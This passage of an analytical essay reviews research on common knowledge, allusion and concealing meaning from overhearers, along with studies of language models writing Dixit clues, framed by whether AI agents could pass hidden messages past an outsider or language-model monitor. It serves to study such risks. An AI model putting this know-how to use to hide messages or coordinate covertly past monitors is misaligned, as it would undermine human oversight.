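With shared losses the threshold is always below one half, and even the electronic mail game no longer prevents a joint attack. Morris and Shin show that there is an equilibrium under any system of messages in which the generals nearly always attack together, provided the enemy is likely enough to be unprepared. The problem also disappears if both generals can commit in advance to following orders. For this reason, Morris and Shin expect coordination to be easier for processors running a protocol than for people with interests of their own. AI agents that pursue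 the same goal, or reliably follow the same rule, would also have this advantage.

Common *p*-belief requires more than high confidence at each level. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, considers a chain in which Nora is confident that Sam is confident that Nora is confident, and so on, with a probability of at least *p* at every link. In common *p*-belief, each level is about what *both* of them believe, and two things that are each 90% likely may be less than 90% likely to be true together. Morris constructs cases in which the chain almost always holds at 0.99 but the same fact is never common 0.51-belief.

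### How much certainty a task needs

An allusion is like a message that may get lost, so a sender can use the same thresholds to decide whether to propose a joint action with one. Suppose the sender will act after alluding, and the partner will act if they understand. If the sender gains 1 when both act and loses 4 when acting alone, the partner's probability of understanding must be at least 0.8 for the proposal to be worthwhile.

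| What the sender has seen | Partner knows the story | Partner understands the next allusion | Largest loss worth risking for a gain of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Three solved clues | 0.84 | 0.79 | 3.9 |
| One unprompted detail | 0.98 | 0.89 | 8.0 |

A listener who solves three clues leaves the sender just short of the threshold for making an allusion, while a single detail the listener offers unprompted is more than enough. Without any evidence that the listener shares the reference, an allusion is still worth trying if the loss from failure would be less than about half the gain from success.

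The partner faces a risk too, because the remark may not have been an allusion. If the remark is only three times as likely to be an allusion as an innocent comment, a partner who stands to lose 4 should do nothing, and a sender who foresees this should not act either. An allusion disguised well enough to fool outsiders may therefore leave the partner too unsure to join in.

People can coordinate even when they have mistaken beliefs about each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if two people each expect the other to go to a certain place, both do best to go there, even if each wrongly thinks the other goes there mindlessly. They still meet, but Lewis did not call this a convention because he required common knowledge of what people do and why. Later philosophers have disputed whether conventions need common knowledge.

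Full common knowledge is necessary if no one may ever act alone. Morris and Shin explain that if every message might get lost, no system of messages can rule out acting alone while still allowing some joint attacks. Common knowledge can also be necessary when people have to match each other on a continuous scale. In their example, two friends want to meet somewhere on a long street, at the open-air bar at one end if it is dry and at the restaurant at the other end if it is wet. One friend sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is right, say, 99% of the time. Both lose in proportion to the square of the distance between them.

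When it is dry, the friend who sees the weather allows for the 1% chance that the other has gone to the restaurant, and so stands 1% of the way towards it. The other friend expects this and moves a little further. This reasoning rules out every plan except those in which both go to one fixed spot, whatever the weather. If they could choose only between the two ends of the street, the forecast would be accurate enough for them to choose by the weather.

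## Experiments in which people hide a meaning from some listeners

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people can speak so that one listener understands and another does not. People do well when the secret is what they are trying to say, but much worse when it is just something they happen to have in view while talking about something else.

Clark distinguishes two ways of hiding a meaning from an overhearer. In concealment, overhearers can tell that they are missing something, as when two colleagues talk in initials. In disguisement, the speaker misleads overhearers into thinking they have understood. The turkey clue was an example of disguisement, because an outsider could take it for an ordinary remark about an awkward gathering.

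### Talking in front of an overhearer

In Clark and Edward Schaefer's *Concealing One's Meaning from Overhearers* (1987), conversation partners tried to refer to things without letting an overhearer find out what they meant. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) list the experiment among studies of how two people establish a reference together. In ordinary talk, a speaker offers a description and the partner accepts it, questions it or suggests a better one, until both are satisfied that they mean the same thing. An overhearer can hear this exchange but can't take part in it.

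Being able to respond helps the partner even if the overhearer hears the whole exchange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the partner understands any one allusion with probability 0.7 and the overhearer with probability 0.25, and that each new allusion gives both a fresh chance.

| What the sender does | Only the partner understands |
|---|---|
| Makes one allusion | 0.525 |
| Always makes two | 0.512 |
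| Makes a second only if the partner looks puzzled | 0.643 |

A second allusion made as a precaution does slightly more harm than good, because it often helps the overhearer when the partner has already understood the first. If the partner can show that the first one failed, the sender risks a second only when the partner still needs it.

Michael Schober and Clark measured this advantage when nobody was hiding anything in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989). One person told another how to arrange 12 complicated figures while an overhearer tried to arrange them too. All three were strangers with the same background information. The people being addressed still placed the figures more accurately than overhearers who had heard the whole conversation. Private background may therefore explain only part of the gap when a partner does better than a silent overhearer in a live conversation.

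### Hidden messages on videotape

Recorded messages remove this difference because viewers can't ask the speaker questions. Fleming and Darley (1991), in *Mixed Messages*, had high-school students record messages about where a secret meeting would take place and which of two objects they preferred. On each subject, a student recorded one truthful message, one misleading message and two with hidden meanings, each intended for a different set of viewers. Anyone else was supposed to come away with a believable but false idea of what the student meant.

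Four audiences then watched the tapes: the other senders, a group of the senders' friends, adult strangers, and a group of the senders' parents. Only the audiences that a hidden message was meant for understood it.

The students managed this with hand signals and teenage slang. A hand signal works much like a code and gives the sender a second channel, so the spoken words can be false while the signal conveys the real message. A sender who has only text must convey both the real message and the misleading one in the same words. Slang is closer to allusion because it relies on what members of a group know. It is also well suited to keeping out parents, who share more personal history with a teenager than almost anyone but belong to another generation. Neither method required the students to find an event that one listener would recognize and another would not, as the sender of the turkey clue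 had to. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can convey a meaning to one audience while hiding it from another, but weaker evidence that they can do so by allusion.

An audience can miss a hidden message in two ways, and the messages about preferences could in principle be used to distinguish them. A viewer who learns nothing from a tape and guesses between the two objects will be right half the time, while a viewer who believes the misleading message will nearly always be wrong. After finding out about the trick, the misled viewer could do very well by choosing the opposite of whatever the sender seemed to prefer. The senders' truthful messages protect against this, because a viewer who can't tell which tapes contain a hidden message would also reverse the correct answers.

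### Success and overconfidence

Van Boven, Kruger and colleagues (2000), in *When Social Worlds Collide*, studied both how well people do at such tasks and how well they think they do. In their first study, participants met two other people separately, acting as a studious nerd with one and a fun-loving party animal with the other. They then met both at once and had to keep up both identities. In the second, participants had to communicate a secret word to one audience while concealing it from another.

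Participants were good at both tasks, which supports Fleming and Darley's finding that people can handle two audiences. The study also showed that participants overestimated how often they succeeded.

The task in the first study may have been easier because the two listeners had different histories with the participant. A remark about being tired on Monday could suggest a weekend in the library to one listener and a weekend of parties to the other. If these histories did help, the participants were benefiting from what each listener already believed, much as the sender of an allusion does. But they only had to avoid contradicting an existing impression, which is easier than using an allusion to lead a listener to one particular secret word.

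Small errors about the parts of the task can make a sender quite overconfident about the whole. Suppose a sender thinks that the partner will understand with probability 0.9 and an outsider with probability 0.1. The sender then expects to reach only the partner 81% of the time. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.25, the real figure is 60%. A sender who gains 1 by succeeding and loses 4 by failing would think the attempt just worth making, with an expected gain of 0.05, but would actually lose 1 on average.

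In *The Closeness-Communication Bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2011) asked people to convey particular meanings with ambiguous phrases, and found that they overestimated their success more with a friend or spouse than with strangers. Shared history gives a sender more to allude to, but it also seems to make people less careful about checking what the other person will understand.

### Leaking a secret while talking about something else

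People can also give away a secret that they aren't trying to communicate to anyone. In *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!* (2006), Liane Wardlow Lane, Michelle Groisman and Victor Ferreira had speakers describe simple shapes to a listener. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2018), in *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication*, explain how the task worked:

1. The speaker hid one of the shapes from the listener, for example a large triangle.
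2. The speaker then described one of the shapes that both could see, for example a smaller triangle. Both earned points if the listener picked it out.
3. The listener could earn extra points by guessing what the hidden shape was, and the speaker was told to prevent this.

The listener could see only one triangle, so "the triangle" would have been enough. But speakers were very likely to say "the small triangle". Because the listener didn't need the word "small" to find the triangle, it suggested that a larger one was behind the cover.

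One unnecessary word can reveal a lot, as a calculation shows, again with invented numbers. Suppose the hidden shape is equally likely to be a larger triangle or a square of the same size as the visible shape. Speakers say "small" 40% of the time when it is the larger triangle and 2% of the time when it is the square. A listener who hears "small" should then be 95% sure that the hidden shape is a larger triangle. If the speaker leaves the word out, that probability falls from 50% to 38%. The listener can infer this because speakers mention size more often when the hidden object makes it seem relevant. A speaker who always mentioned size, or never did, would reveal nothing about the hidden shape.

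Speakers had covered the shape themselves, so they knew exactly what the listener could and couldn't see, but they still gave the secret away. Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira also tested whether speakers could stop by trying. They told speakers to conceal the hidden shape on half of the trials, and speakers referred to it more often on those trials than on the others.

The usual explanation is salience, or how strongly something stands out to the speaker. A triangle's small size is its most noticeable feature when it is next to a larger triangle. When the hidden shape was a square of the same size, speakers saw no such contrast and did not mention size. Damen and colleagues describe a stricter test by Constantijn Kaland and colleagues, in which the hidden shape always differed in size from the one being described. Speakers said "small triangle" more often when the hidden shape was a large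 triangle than when it was a large square. A difference in size therefore did not fully explain the leaks, since it mattered more when it was the only difference between the two shapes.

Color, by contrast, stands out whatever a shape is next to, and speakers were no more likely to mention it when the hidden shape was a differently colored triangle than when it was a differently colored square.

Salience can also explain why trying to keep the secret backfired. To avoid mentioning something, a person has to keep it in mind, which makes it more likely to slip out. Wardlow Lane and Michael Liersch later studied speakers with a stronger motive for secrecy and found that the motive again made leaks more likely. Ferreira and Wardlow Lane found that speakers are especially prone to leaks when they have too little mental capacity left to correct themselves.

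Reminding speakers what their listener can see does not reliably stop them from leaking information. Damen and colleagues tested 90 pairs of students, with the speaker in each pair describing shapes on 40 trials. Before each description, a third of the speakers marked the three shapes their listener could see, another third marked the four they could see themselves, and the rest did neither. Speakers who had just marked what the listener could see still referred to information the listener lacked. Speakers who said they had considered the listener's perspective leaked less, but this is only a correlation. They may have noticed that they had said just "the triangle" and concluded afterwards that they had been thinking of the listener.

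Vanlangendonck and colleagues (2013) used a similar task in which speakers could see competing objects that their listener could not. Speakers distinguished between shared and private information from the early stages of planning a description, and there was no sign that adapting it to the listener took them extra time. The earlier results therefore don't mean that speakers always start from their own point of view and then correct it. The two sets of findings are compatible if speakers usually account for what the listener can't see, but sometimes let a contrast that only they can see influence their choice of words.

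Fleming and Darley's students had a different problem from the speakers who described triangles. The students planned their messages around a secret they wanted some viewers to learn. The speakers were concentrating on a visible shape, while a hidden one affected which of its features they noticed. Someone composing an allusion faces both problems, because they have to plan a remark around the secret while leaving out any detail that would look odd to an outsider.

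But the partner may need such a detail. In the triangle task, the listener learned about the hidden shape from a word that had no other purpose. Likewise, a phrase that adds nothing to a remark's ordinary meaning may prompt the partner to look for a story behind it, but it may also make an attentive outsider suspicious. If the sender removes the phrase, the outsider is less likely to suspect a hidden meaning, but the partner is more likely to miss it.

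### Longer conversations and more suspicious outsiders

Participants in these experiments hid meanings because they were asked to, so the results are reasonable evidence of what people can do but weak evidence of how often they would think of doing it. Telling the partner that there is a secret word to find can also make the task easier, because the partner then has a reason to examine every odd remark. In ordinary conversation, the partner must first notice that a remark is odd. The same warning would help an outsider, so an experiment that warns only the partner makes messages seem more private than they are.

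The effect of short sessions is less clear, because a longer conversation could make hiding a meaning either harder or easier. If an outsider has a 5% chance of noticing any one hidden message, a sender who sends only one will probably get away with it. After 20 messages, the chance that the outsider has noticed at least one is 64%, assuming the chances are independent. An outsider who has noticed one will also watch later messages more closely. But a long conversation also gives the sender and partner new experiences to allude to, and lets them turn an allusion that worked into a code. This helps them only if the outsider missed part of their history, since an outsider who heard all of it would know about the same experiences.

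The outsiders in these studies were also people with ordinary patience and knowledge. A language model used as a monitor would be harder to fool because it can replay a message many times, compare it with everything else the sender has said and look up unfamiliar phrases. Outsiders watching a videotape cannot test a suspicion, but a monitor that can interrupt could ask the sender to rephrase the message. A literal paraphrase of the turkey clue might keep the awkward meeting but lose the phrase that reminded the partner of the story.

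## Experiments on how people judge what a listener knows

The students who hid messages on videotape knew who would be watching, but speakers more often have to work out whether a listener will recognize a reference. *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience* gives the example of a speaker who tells someone to get off the bus "one stop before I do." The listener understands every word but doesn't know where the speaker will get off.

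Psychologists have mostly studied these judgments with proper names, which are useless to anyone who hasn't learned what they refer to.

### New Yorkers and newcomers

Ellen Isaacs and Clark's *References in Conversations Between Experts and Novices* (1987) describes an experiment in which pairs of people went through postcards of New York several times. In some pairs both people knew the city, in some neither did, and in the rest only one did.

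A speaker could name a landmark, describe what the picture showed, or do both. A listener who accepted a name without comment probably recognized it, while one who asked what the building looked like probably didn't.

The partners changed how they spoke almost immediately. When talking to newcomers, New Yorkers relied less on names and more on what anyone could see in the picture. They also supplied some names, and the newcomers learned some of these, which made later references shorter. Using a name therefore becomes weaker evidence of knowing New York as a conversation goes on. A listener who is the first to say "Citicorp Center" probably knows the city, but one who says it in the last round may have learned it a few minutes earlier.

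Speakers can use an accent to judge what a listener knows before any names come up. In 1968 Douglas Kingsbury, a student at Harvard, stopped people in Boston and asked the way to a well-known department store, sometimes in a local accent and sometimes in a rural Missouri one. People gave longer and more detailed directions when he used the Missouri accent, much as they did when he said he was from out of town. Nothing else in his question suggested that he was lost, so they were estimating what he knew from the group he seemed to belong to.

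### Estimating how many people know something

Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss measured how well people estimate what others know. In *Accuracy and Bias in Estimates of Others' Knowledge* (1991), they asked people what proportion of others would recognize various New York landmarks, and compared the answers with the proportion who actually did. In *Coordination of Knowledge in Communication* (1992), they did the same with public figures and everyday objects. People could generally tell which things were widely known and which were not, but their estimates were biased toward their own knowledge. Those who recognized something gave higher estimates for it than those who didn't.

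Some bias of this kind is reasonable. Suppose a woman has no idea how famous a landmark is, and considers every proportion of people who would recognize it, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. Her best estimate of that proportion is one half, which rises to two thirds if she recognizes the landmark herself and falls to one third if she doesn't. Her own knowledge is a sample of one, and it should count for less when she has other evidence. If she had already asked eight people and four had recognized the landmark, her estimate would be 55% if she recognized it too and 45% if she didn't. A gap between the estimates of people who know a thing and people who don't is therefore a mistake only if it is larger than one extra observation justifies.

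Fussell and Krauss also had people describe the public figures so that someone else could pick them out. Speakers gave less descriptive information about a person they thought others would recognize. They may have been using their estimates of what others knew, but their own knowledge could also explain the result. Someone who knows an actor's name can use it and will tend to think that others know it too, so the estimates and messages could be correlated even if speakers never consulted their estimates.

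In *I Know What You Know*, Lau, Chiu and Hong modified the procedure to address weaknesses in the earlier evidence. They first asked participants which of 30 landmarks they knew and how many other people would know each one. They concluded that people use estimates of a listener's knowledge when they compose messages.

### Keysar's objection

*Unconfounding Common Ground* (Keysar, 1997) argues that many experiments on common ground can't show whether people rely on mutual knowledge, because people would respond the same way if they considered only their own perspective. Keysar once asked a florist "How much is that flower?" while waving at a large display, and she immediately told him the price of a bird of paradise. Her answer is usually explained by saying she relied on the mutual knowledge that the flower stood out to both of them, but she would have given the same answer if she had thought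 only about which flower stood out to her.

The problem is general, because each person also individually knows anything that is in their common ground. Keysar compares researchers who overlook this to an assistant professor who asks a saint to bless his papers, but only the good ones, and credits the blessing when journals accept them. The professor would have to compare blessed and unblessed papers of the same quality, and an experimenter testing for common ground likewise has to keep the information the same and vary only whether it is in common ground.

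One of Keysar's examples is an experiment in which people read about Jane, who complains to her roommate Gloria about having dinner at her cousin's house. Jane then goes out, and in one version the story follows Gloria until Jane returns. When Jane came home, readers sometimes found it easier to recognize "cousin" as a word from the story. The researchers took this to mean that readers keep track of what Jane and Gloria both know. Keysar objected that Jane's return might simply have reminded readers of the cousin. A better test would compare this story with one in which Jane comes home to a roommate who has never heard of the cousin.

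The same standard applies to the postcards. When two New Yorkers use landmark names with each other, this is weak evidence that they track what the listener knows, because they would do the same if each considered only their own knowledge. When New Yorkers use fewer names with a newcomer, the evidence is better, since they still know the names. But they might just be reacting to puzzled questions, without tracking what the newcomer knows.

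Keysar and his colleagues think that people start from their own perspective and correct it only with effort, often after something has gone wrong. Shali Wu and Keysar taught people names for a set of shapes, and taught their partners some of the same names. Speakers who shared most of the names with their partner were more likely than those who shared fewer to use names the partner had never learned. Wu and Keysar concluded that speakers go by a rough sense of how much knowledge they share with their partner and do not track each name separately.

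The closeness bias fits this account. In one experiment by Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, people followed instructions from a friend or a stranger who couldn't see some of the objects in front of them. People instructed by a friend were more likely to look at and reach for an object that the speaker couldn't see. The researchers suggest that people watch for differences in perspective with strangers because they know they have to, and take less care with friends.

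### The reply from the common-ground side

Daphna Heller and colleagues repeated Wu and Keysar's experiment and looked at how speakers used the names their partner hadn't learned. Speakers almost always added a description, as someone might say "Rockefeller Center, the place with the skating rink." They planned the description from the start rather than adding it after their partner seemed confused, so their use of these names did not show that they had forgotten what their partner knew.

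*What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) reviews this work and a follow-up by Kristen Gorman and colleagues, in which speakers learned invented names for invented creatures. Some speakers learned the shared names together with their partner. Others learned them alone, and the experimenters told them that their partner had learned the same ones. All the speakers then learned more names that their partner never saw. Those who had learned alongside their partner were much less likely to use these private names without a description. But even speakers who had learned all the names alone used a name without a description far more often when their partner knew it. Their own knowledge can't explain this difference, since they knew all the names themselves.

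A third group learned the names with one person and then talked to a new partner, having been told that this partner had learned the same names as the first. These speakers avoided using private names without a description nearly as well as those who had learned with their partner, but they added descriptions much more often, even to names the new partner knew. They seem to have applied what they had learned about the first person to the new partner, but with less confidence.

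This answers the claim that speakers consider only what they know themselves, but it doesn't fully meet Keysar's standard. The experiments varied whether the partner knew a name, and a speaker could respond to that without considering whether the knowledge was mutual. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) came closer to meeting the standard. As two people repeatedly referred to the same figures, their references became much shorter, with one pair going from 54 words for a figure in the first round to 11 in the third and four in the sixth. The speaker then did the task with a new partner. References stayed short if the new partner had sat in on the earlier conversation as a silent participant. They were less efficient if the new partner had only overheard it, even though overhearers had heard the same words.

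### Learning what a stranger knows

Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus tested whether people learn about a partner from the partner's choice of words. They trained two experts on a role-playing game whose creatures and symbols had invented names. Each expert guided novices through the game, and most novices didn't reach the last stages. The next day, each expert worked with some novices they had guided and some the other expert had guided. The experts judged which names each novice knew before and after a task in which the novice told them how to arrange pictures of the creatures.

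The table shows how the experts did. The first and last rows follow from the percentages that Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus report.

| | Familiar novice | New novice |
|---|---|---|
| Names the novice knew | 34% | 33% |
| Names the expert expected the novice to know, before the task | 34% | 16% |
| Names the expert expected the novice to know, after the task | 22% | 15% |
| Correct judgments before the task | 80% | 68% |
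| Correct judgments after the task | 79% | 79% |
| Correct judgments if the expert had always said "doesn't know" | 66% | 67% |

With a new novice, the experts were initially hardly more accurate than if they had assumed the novice knew nothing. After one conversation, they judged new novices as accurately as familiar ones. They had a much better idea of which names new novices knew, though they didn't expect them to know more names than before. Before the task, 57% of the names they expected a new novice to know were ones the novice knew, compared with 91% afterwards.

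Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus see signs of the "curse of knowledge," the tendency to assume that others know what we know, in the experts' early mistakes. This is doubtful as a general description, because the table shows that the experts expected new novices to know only about half as many names as they themselves knew. With familiar novices, nearly all the names that experts wrongly expected them to know were ones the novices had learned the day before and forgotten. An expert who had watched a novice learn a name had good reason to expect the novice to know it.

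The experts treated a novice's use of a name as strong evidence that the novice knew it, and the use of only a description as evidence that the novice did not. The second inference was risky, because novices used only a description for 48% of the items whose names they knew. This may be why the experts became too pessimistic about the novices they had guided themselves.

Using one name can also suggest that a person knows other names. One novice had finished the game, which few did, and mentioned its last creature, "King Floogelor." The expert, who hadn't guided her, was surprised and afterwards rated her more likely to know every name in the game. This happened only once, so Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus tested the idea in a partly scripted online game. Players could infer from one name, used with a description, which other names a partner was likely to know.

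The first experiment had only two experts, so it is better evidence that people can make such inferences than that they usually do. The experts also had to rate their partners' knowledge repeatedly, which probably made them pay more attention to it than people do in conversation.

### The butcher and the baker

Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested whether it matters to people that knowledge is common, and not just shared, in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Each participant played a butcher or a baker. They could work alone for a certain profit or try to work with the other to make hot dogs. Working together could pay more, but only if both chose it. The participant always knew that it would pay more that day, and the experimenters varied what else the participant knew:

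- **Private knowledge:** a messenger told the participant, who didn't know whether the partner had heard.
- **Shared knowledge:** the participant also knew that the messenger was telling the partner. In the simplest version, the partner didn't know that the participant had heard.
- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announced the news to both.

Participants were least willing to try working together when their knowledge was private, more willing when it was shared, and most willing when it was common. The comparison between shared and common knowledge meets Keysar's standard because both people had the same information about the profits in each case. But the participants were choosing what to do, not interpreting what somebody said.

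The middle result is odd because, in the simplest version of shared knowledge, the partner has only private knowledge, and few people with only private knowledge risk cooperating. A participant who thought this through would usually work alone. Those who tried to cooperate anyway may have considered only that the partner knew about the profit, and not how the situation looked to the partner.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that makes it safe to coordinate. A simpler possibility, in line with common *p*-belief, is that a public announcement just makes people more confident that their partner will join in. If working alone earns 1, working together earns 1.5 and trying to cooperate alone earns nothing, a participant needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the partner will cooperate. A loudspeaker announcement could bring many people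 above that threshold even if they have no special concept of common knowledge.

Outside the laboratory, people often rely on what everyone in a group knows without anyone stating it. The New Yorker's *Do You Know What I Know*, which discusses Pinker's later work on the subject, gives the example of pedestrians in New York, who often stand in the street while waiting to cross. The city's drivers expect this and allow for it. A driver from elsewhere might brake, so the habit works only among people who can assume that the others are used to it.

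### From names to allusions

Speakers in these experiments who weren't sure that a listener knew a name could add a description, and the listener would understand either way. The sender of an allusion can't add a description without also helping the outsider. For example, saying that the awkward family meeting was a Thanksgiving dinner makes the turkey easy for everyone to find. A sender therefore has to be more certain of what the partner knows than a New Yorker talking about postcards, and has fewer ways to become certain.

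The sender could first try a harmless test, mentioning an unimportant detail from the story to see whether the listener recognizes it, much as a New Yorker could say "Citicorp Center" and wait for a reply. But an outsider who hears the exchange may learn the detail too, as the newcomers learned names.

The experiments provide less evidence on whether success is a good cue to what a listener knows. Pairs arranging postcards could keep talking until they agreed on a picture, so a newcomer could choose correctly with the help of a description. A correct choice therefore showed that the reference had worked, but not that the listener knew New York. To find out how much people learn about a listener from success alone, an experimenter would have to stop the listener from asking questions or using names, and let the speaker see only which picture the listener chose.

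## Clues by people and language models in a picture game

Players of the board game Dixit can't ask the speaker questions, and the speaker learns only which picture each of them chose. Libellud's *Dixit* has 84 cards with dreamlike pictures and no text, and three to eight people can play. The picture game in which the turkey clue appeared follows its rules. A round goes like this:

1. Each player holds six cards. One player, the storyteller, secretly picks one of them and gives a clue to it, which can be a word, a sentence or even a poem.
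2. Each of the other players picks the card from their own hand that best fits the clue.
3. The players shuffle these cards together with the storyteller's and turn them face up. Everyone except the storyteller then votes for the card they think is the storyteller's. Nobody may vote for their own card.

If some but not all of the voters find the storyteller's card, the storyteller and each voter who found it score 3 points. If everyone or nobody finds it, the storyteller scores nothing and all the others get 2 points. Voters also get a point for each vote their own card receives. The first player to reach 30 points wins.

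A storyteller who just describes the card will therefore usually score nothing. Hendrix and Spronck, in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Card Games*, sorted the clues people gave in online games by how they avoid this. Some people hide the name of an object in an ordinary phrase, such as "is your file in the cloud?" for a card with a cloud on it. Others give clues that take two steps to solve. For example, the clue for a card that looks like a scene from the film *The Truman Show* could be "Cue the sun". Listeners who remember the line can connect it to the film, and then the film to the card. Others may just look for a sun.

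### A tournament between models

Ahuja and colleagues had seven models play 100 four-player games of their version. They made a new deck of 156 cards with an image generator, asking for surreal paintings that each combined four random things, such as animals, plants and vehicles. In this tournament, the models had no stories in their prompts and no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers explained the scoring in the instructions and told the storyteller to aim for a clue that some, but not all, of the other players would solve.

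A clue counted as obvious if all three voters found the card, obscure if none did, and just right if one or two did.

| Model | Obvious | Obscure | Just right | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 8% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 3% | 38% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 2% | 26% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 3% | 23% | 23% |
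| GPT-5 | 75% | 1% | 24% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76% | 2% | 23% | 23% |

When the models failed as storytellers, it was nearly always because the clue was too easy. For a card showing a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department." The clue is a pun rather than a simple description, but the word "heads" still gives the card away to anyone who can see it.

The share of games won is a poor measure of how good a model's clues were. Gemma gave the most just-right clues but won only about a quarter of its games, which is what we would expect if all four players were equally good. In an average game, a player was the storyteller fewer than four times and could score at most about 11 points that way. Most of a player's other points came from voting and from the 2 points that everyone else gets when a storyteller fails.

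In *DIXITWORLD*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a separate four-player tournament with six mostly older models and got similar results. Storytellers scored in only about 22% of rounds. Gemma 3 27B was again the best storyteller, scoring in 32%. GPT-4o scored in 19% of its rounds as storyteller, although in a separate test it picked the right picture out of six 76% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that many models judge language better than they produce it.

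Gemma did best in both tournaments, which is odd because it is much less capable than GPT-5 at most things. Mo and colleagues observed that smaller models tend to write more imaginative but less precise clues, while larger ones are too specific. Gemma may therefore have scored well because its clues were imprecise, without being any better at judging what the other players would understand.

### What an empty clue would score

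Suppose the storyteller gives a clue that fits every card equally well, such as "A picture." If the three voters then choose at random, each has one chance in three of finding the storyteller's card, because each can choose among the three cards that aren't their own. All three find it with probability 1/27, and none of them does with probability 8/27. They therefore split with probability

1 − 1/27 − 8/27 = 2/3.

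An empty clue would be just right in 67% of rounds, compared with 40% for the best model. It would earn about 7.4 points in an average game, compared with 4.3 for Gemma. The figures for the empty clue are calculated, because nobody in the tournament tried it.

The calculation assumes that voters choose independently, but language models might not. For example, they might all prefer the first card in the list. If all three voters ranked the cards in the same order, they would split only when the storyteller's card came second, because the owner of the top card would have to vote for the next one. That would happen in 25% of rounds, which is still slightly higher than the rate for four of the seven models.

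An empty clue is also different from a misleading one. Balepur, Nguyen and Ki (*Can They Dixit?*, 2025) point out that if a clue has nothing to do with the storyteller's card, another player may hold a card that fits it, and that card will attract most of the votes. They included a player that voted at random and took its clues from a fixed list, regardless of its card. It averaged about 9 points a game, while the five models it played averaged 19 to 29. Its low score doesn't contradict the calculation, since many of its clues were probably misleading and it also lost points by voting badly.

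A storyteller who can't tell the voters apart can do only a little better than an empty clue. If each voter finds the card independently with probability *p*, they split with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 75%, when *p* is one half. When *p* is two thirds it is 67%, so a fairly good clue scores exactly as often as an empty one. A storyteller who consistently did better than 75% would probably be getting through to some listeners and not others. (The spark coefficient, which Ahuja and colleagues used when two players shared stories, looks for this directly.)

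The models' clues carried plenty of information about the card, but nearly everyone could use it. Most of the clues were obvious and few were obscure, whereas random voting would make only 4% obvious and 30% obscure.

People don't beat the baseline either. In *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026) found that people's clues split the voters in 60% of a sample of 200 four-player online rounds. In the games that Hendrix and Spronck collected from the same website, players found the card 53% of the time with four cards on the table. At that success rate, voters would have split in 75% of rounds if every clue had been equally hard and people had voted independently. That 75% is probably too high, because some clues were easy for everyone and others were hard for everyone.

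### Remembering earlier rounds

A storyteller who remembers that everyone found the last card could make the next clue less direct. To test this, Ahuja and colleagues ran three-player games in which one model played against two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, either with no memory or with a record of the last three rounds. Each model played 20 games without memory and 20 with the record.

| Model | Just-right clues without memory | With memory | Games won without memory | With memory |
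|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 17% | 20% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 19% | 25% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 7% | 7% | 53% | 25% |

Two of the models improved but still gave obvious clues about 80% of the time. All of these scores are well below chance, because an empty clue would split two voters, each choosing between two cards, in half of all rounds. Two copies of one model are likely to vote alike, which makes them harder to split with any clue.

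The large changes in games won are misleading. When every storyteller gives obvious clues, all three players gain points at the same rate, so one or two successful clues can decide a game. GPT-5 won half as many games with memory as without it, even though its clues hardly changed, which suggests that luck strongly affected who won.

### People and models describing the same cards

Kommers and colleagues first tried to score clues by how people or models voted. In pilot studies, too many meaningless clues passed because somebody guessed right, so they asked a panel to rate the clues instead.

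The researchers started from 116,226 rounds that people had played online between 2012 and 2021. They chose 350 five-player rounds, each with the storyteller's clue and the five cards on the table, and asked six open-weight models to write a clue for the storyteller's card. A panel then saw 78 human clues and 72 model clues, from Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, without knowing which were which. For each clue, panel members guessed the card and then rated the clue from 1 to 3 on four scales.

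| Average rating | People | Both models | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (1 = too vague, 2 = about right, 3 = too specific) | 1.93 | 2.39 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Cultural knowledge needed (1 = none, 3 = specialized) | 1.82 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Literal description | 1.55 | 2.21 | 1.86 | 2.55 |
| Figurative language | 2.37 | 1.94 | 2.25 | 1.64 |

The models' clues were too specific on average, but only because of Qwen's. Gemma's were about as specific as people's. Neither model used much cultural knowledge, which matters more for the question of private messages. For a card showing a woman in a snowy landscape, one person gave the clue "Let it go", a song from the film *Frozen*, and three of the four voters found the card. Gemma's clue was "Lost in wintry contemplation." Both clues are ambiguous, but only the allusion to *Frozen* lets the storyteller choose between listeners,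 because people who have seen the film are more likely to understand it.

The comparison has a few weaknesses. The people chose which card to play, often with a clue already in mind, while the models had to write about a card they were given. The panel consisted of five of the paper's authors, who knew what they expected to find. They may also have been able to guess where many clues came from, since nearly all the models' clues were longer than four words and fewer than half of the people's were. But the difference in cultural references is large, and even a biased panel seems unlikely to have missed many references in the models' clues.

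The result also held up in a larger comparison. All six models wrote clues for all 350 rounds under each of two prompts. One prompt explained only the rules, and the other also advised the models to consider how the other players would see the clue and to use "emotions, metaphors, allusions" and other figurative language. Two Gemini models did the rating this time, after Kommers and colleagues had checked that they agreed with the panel about as well as its members agreed with one another.

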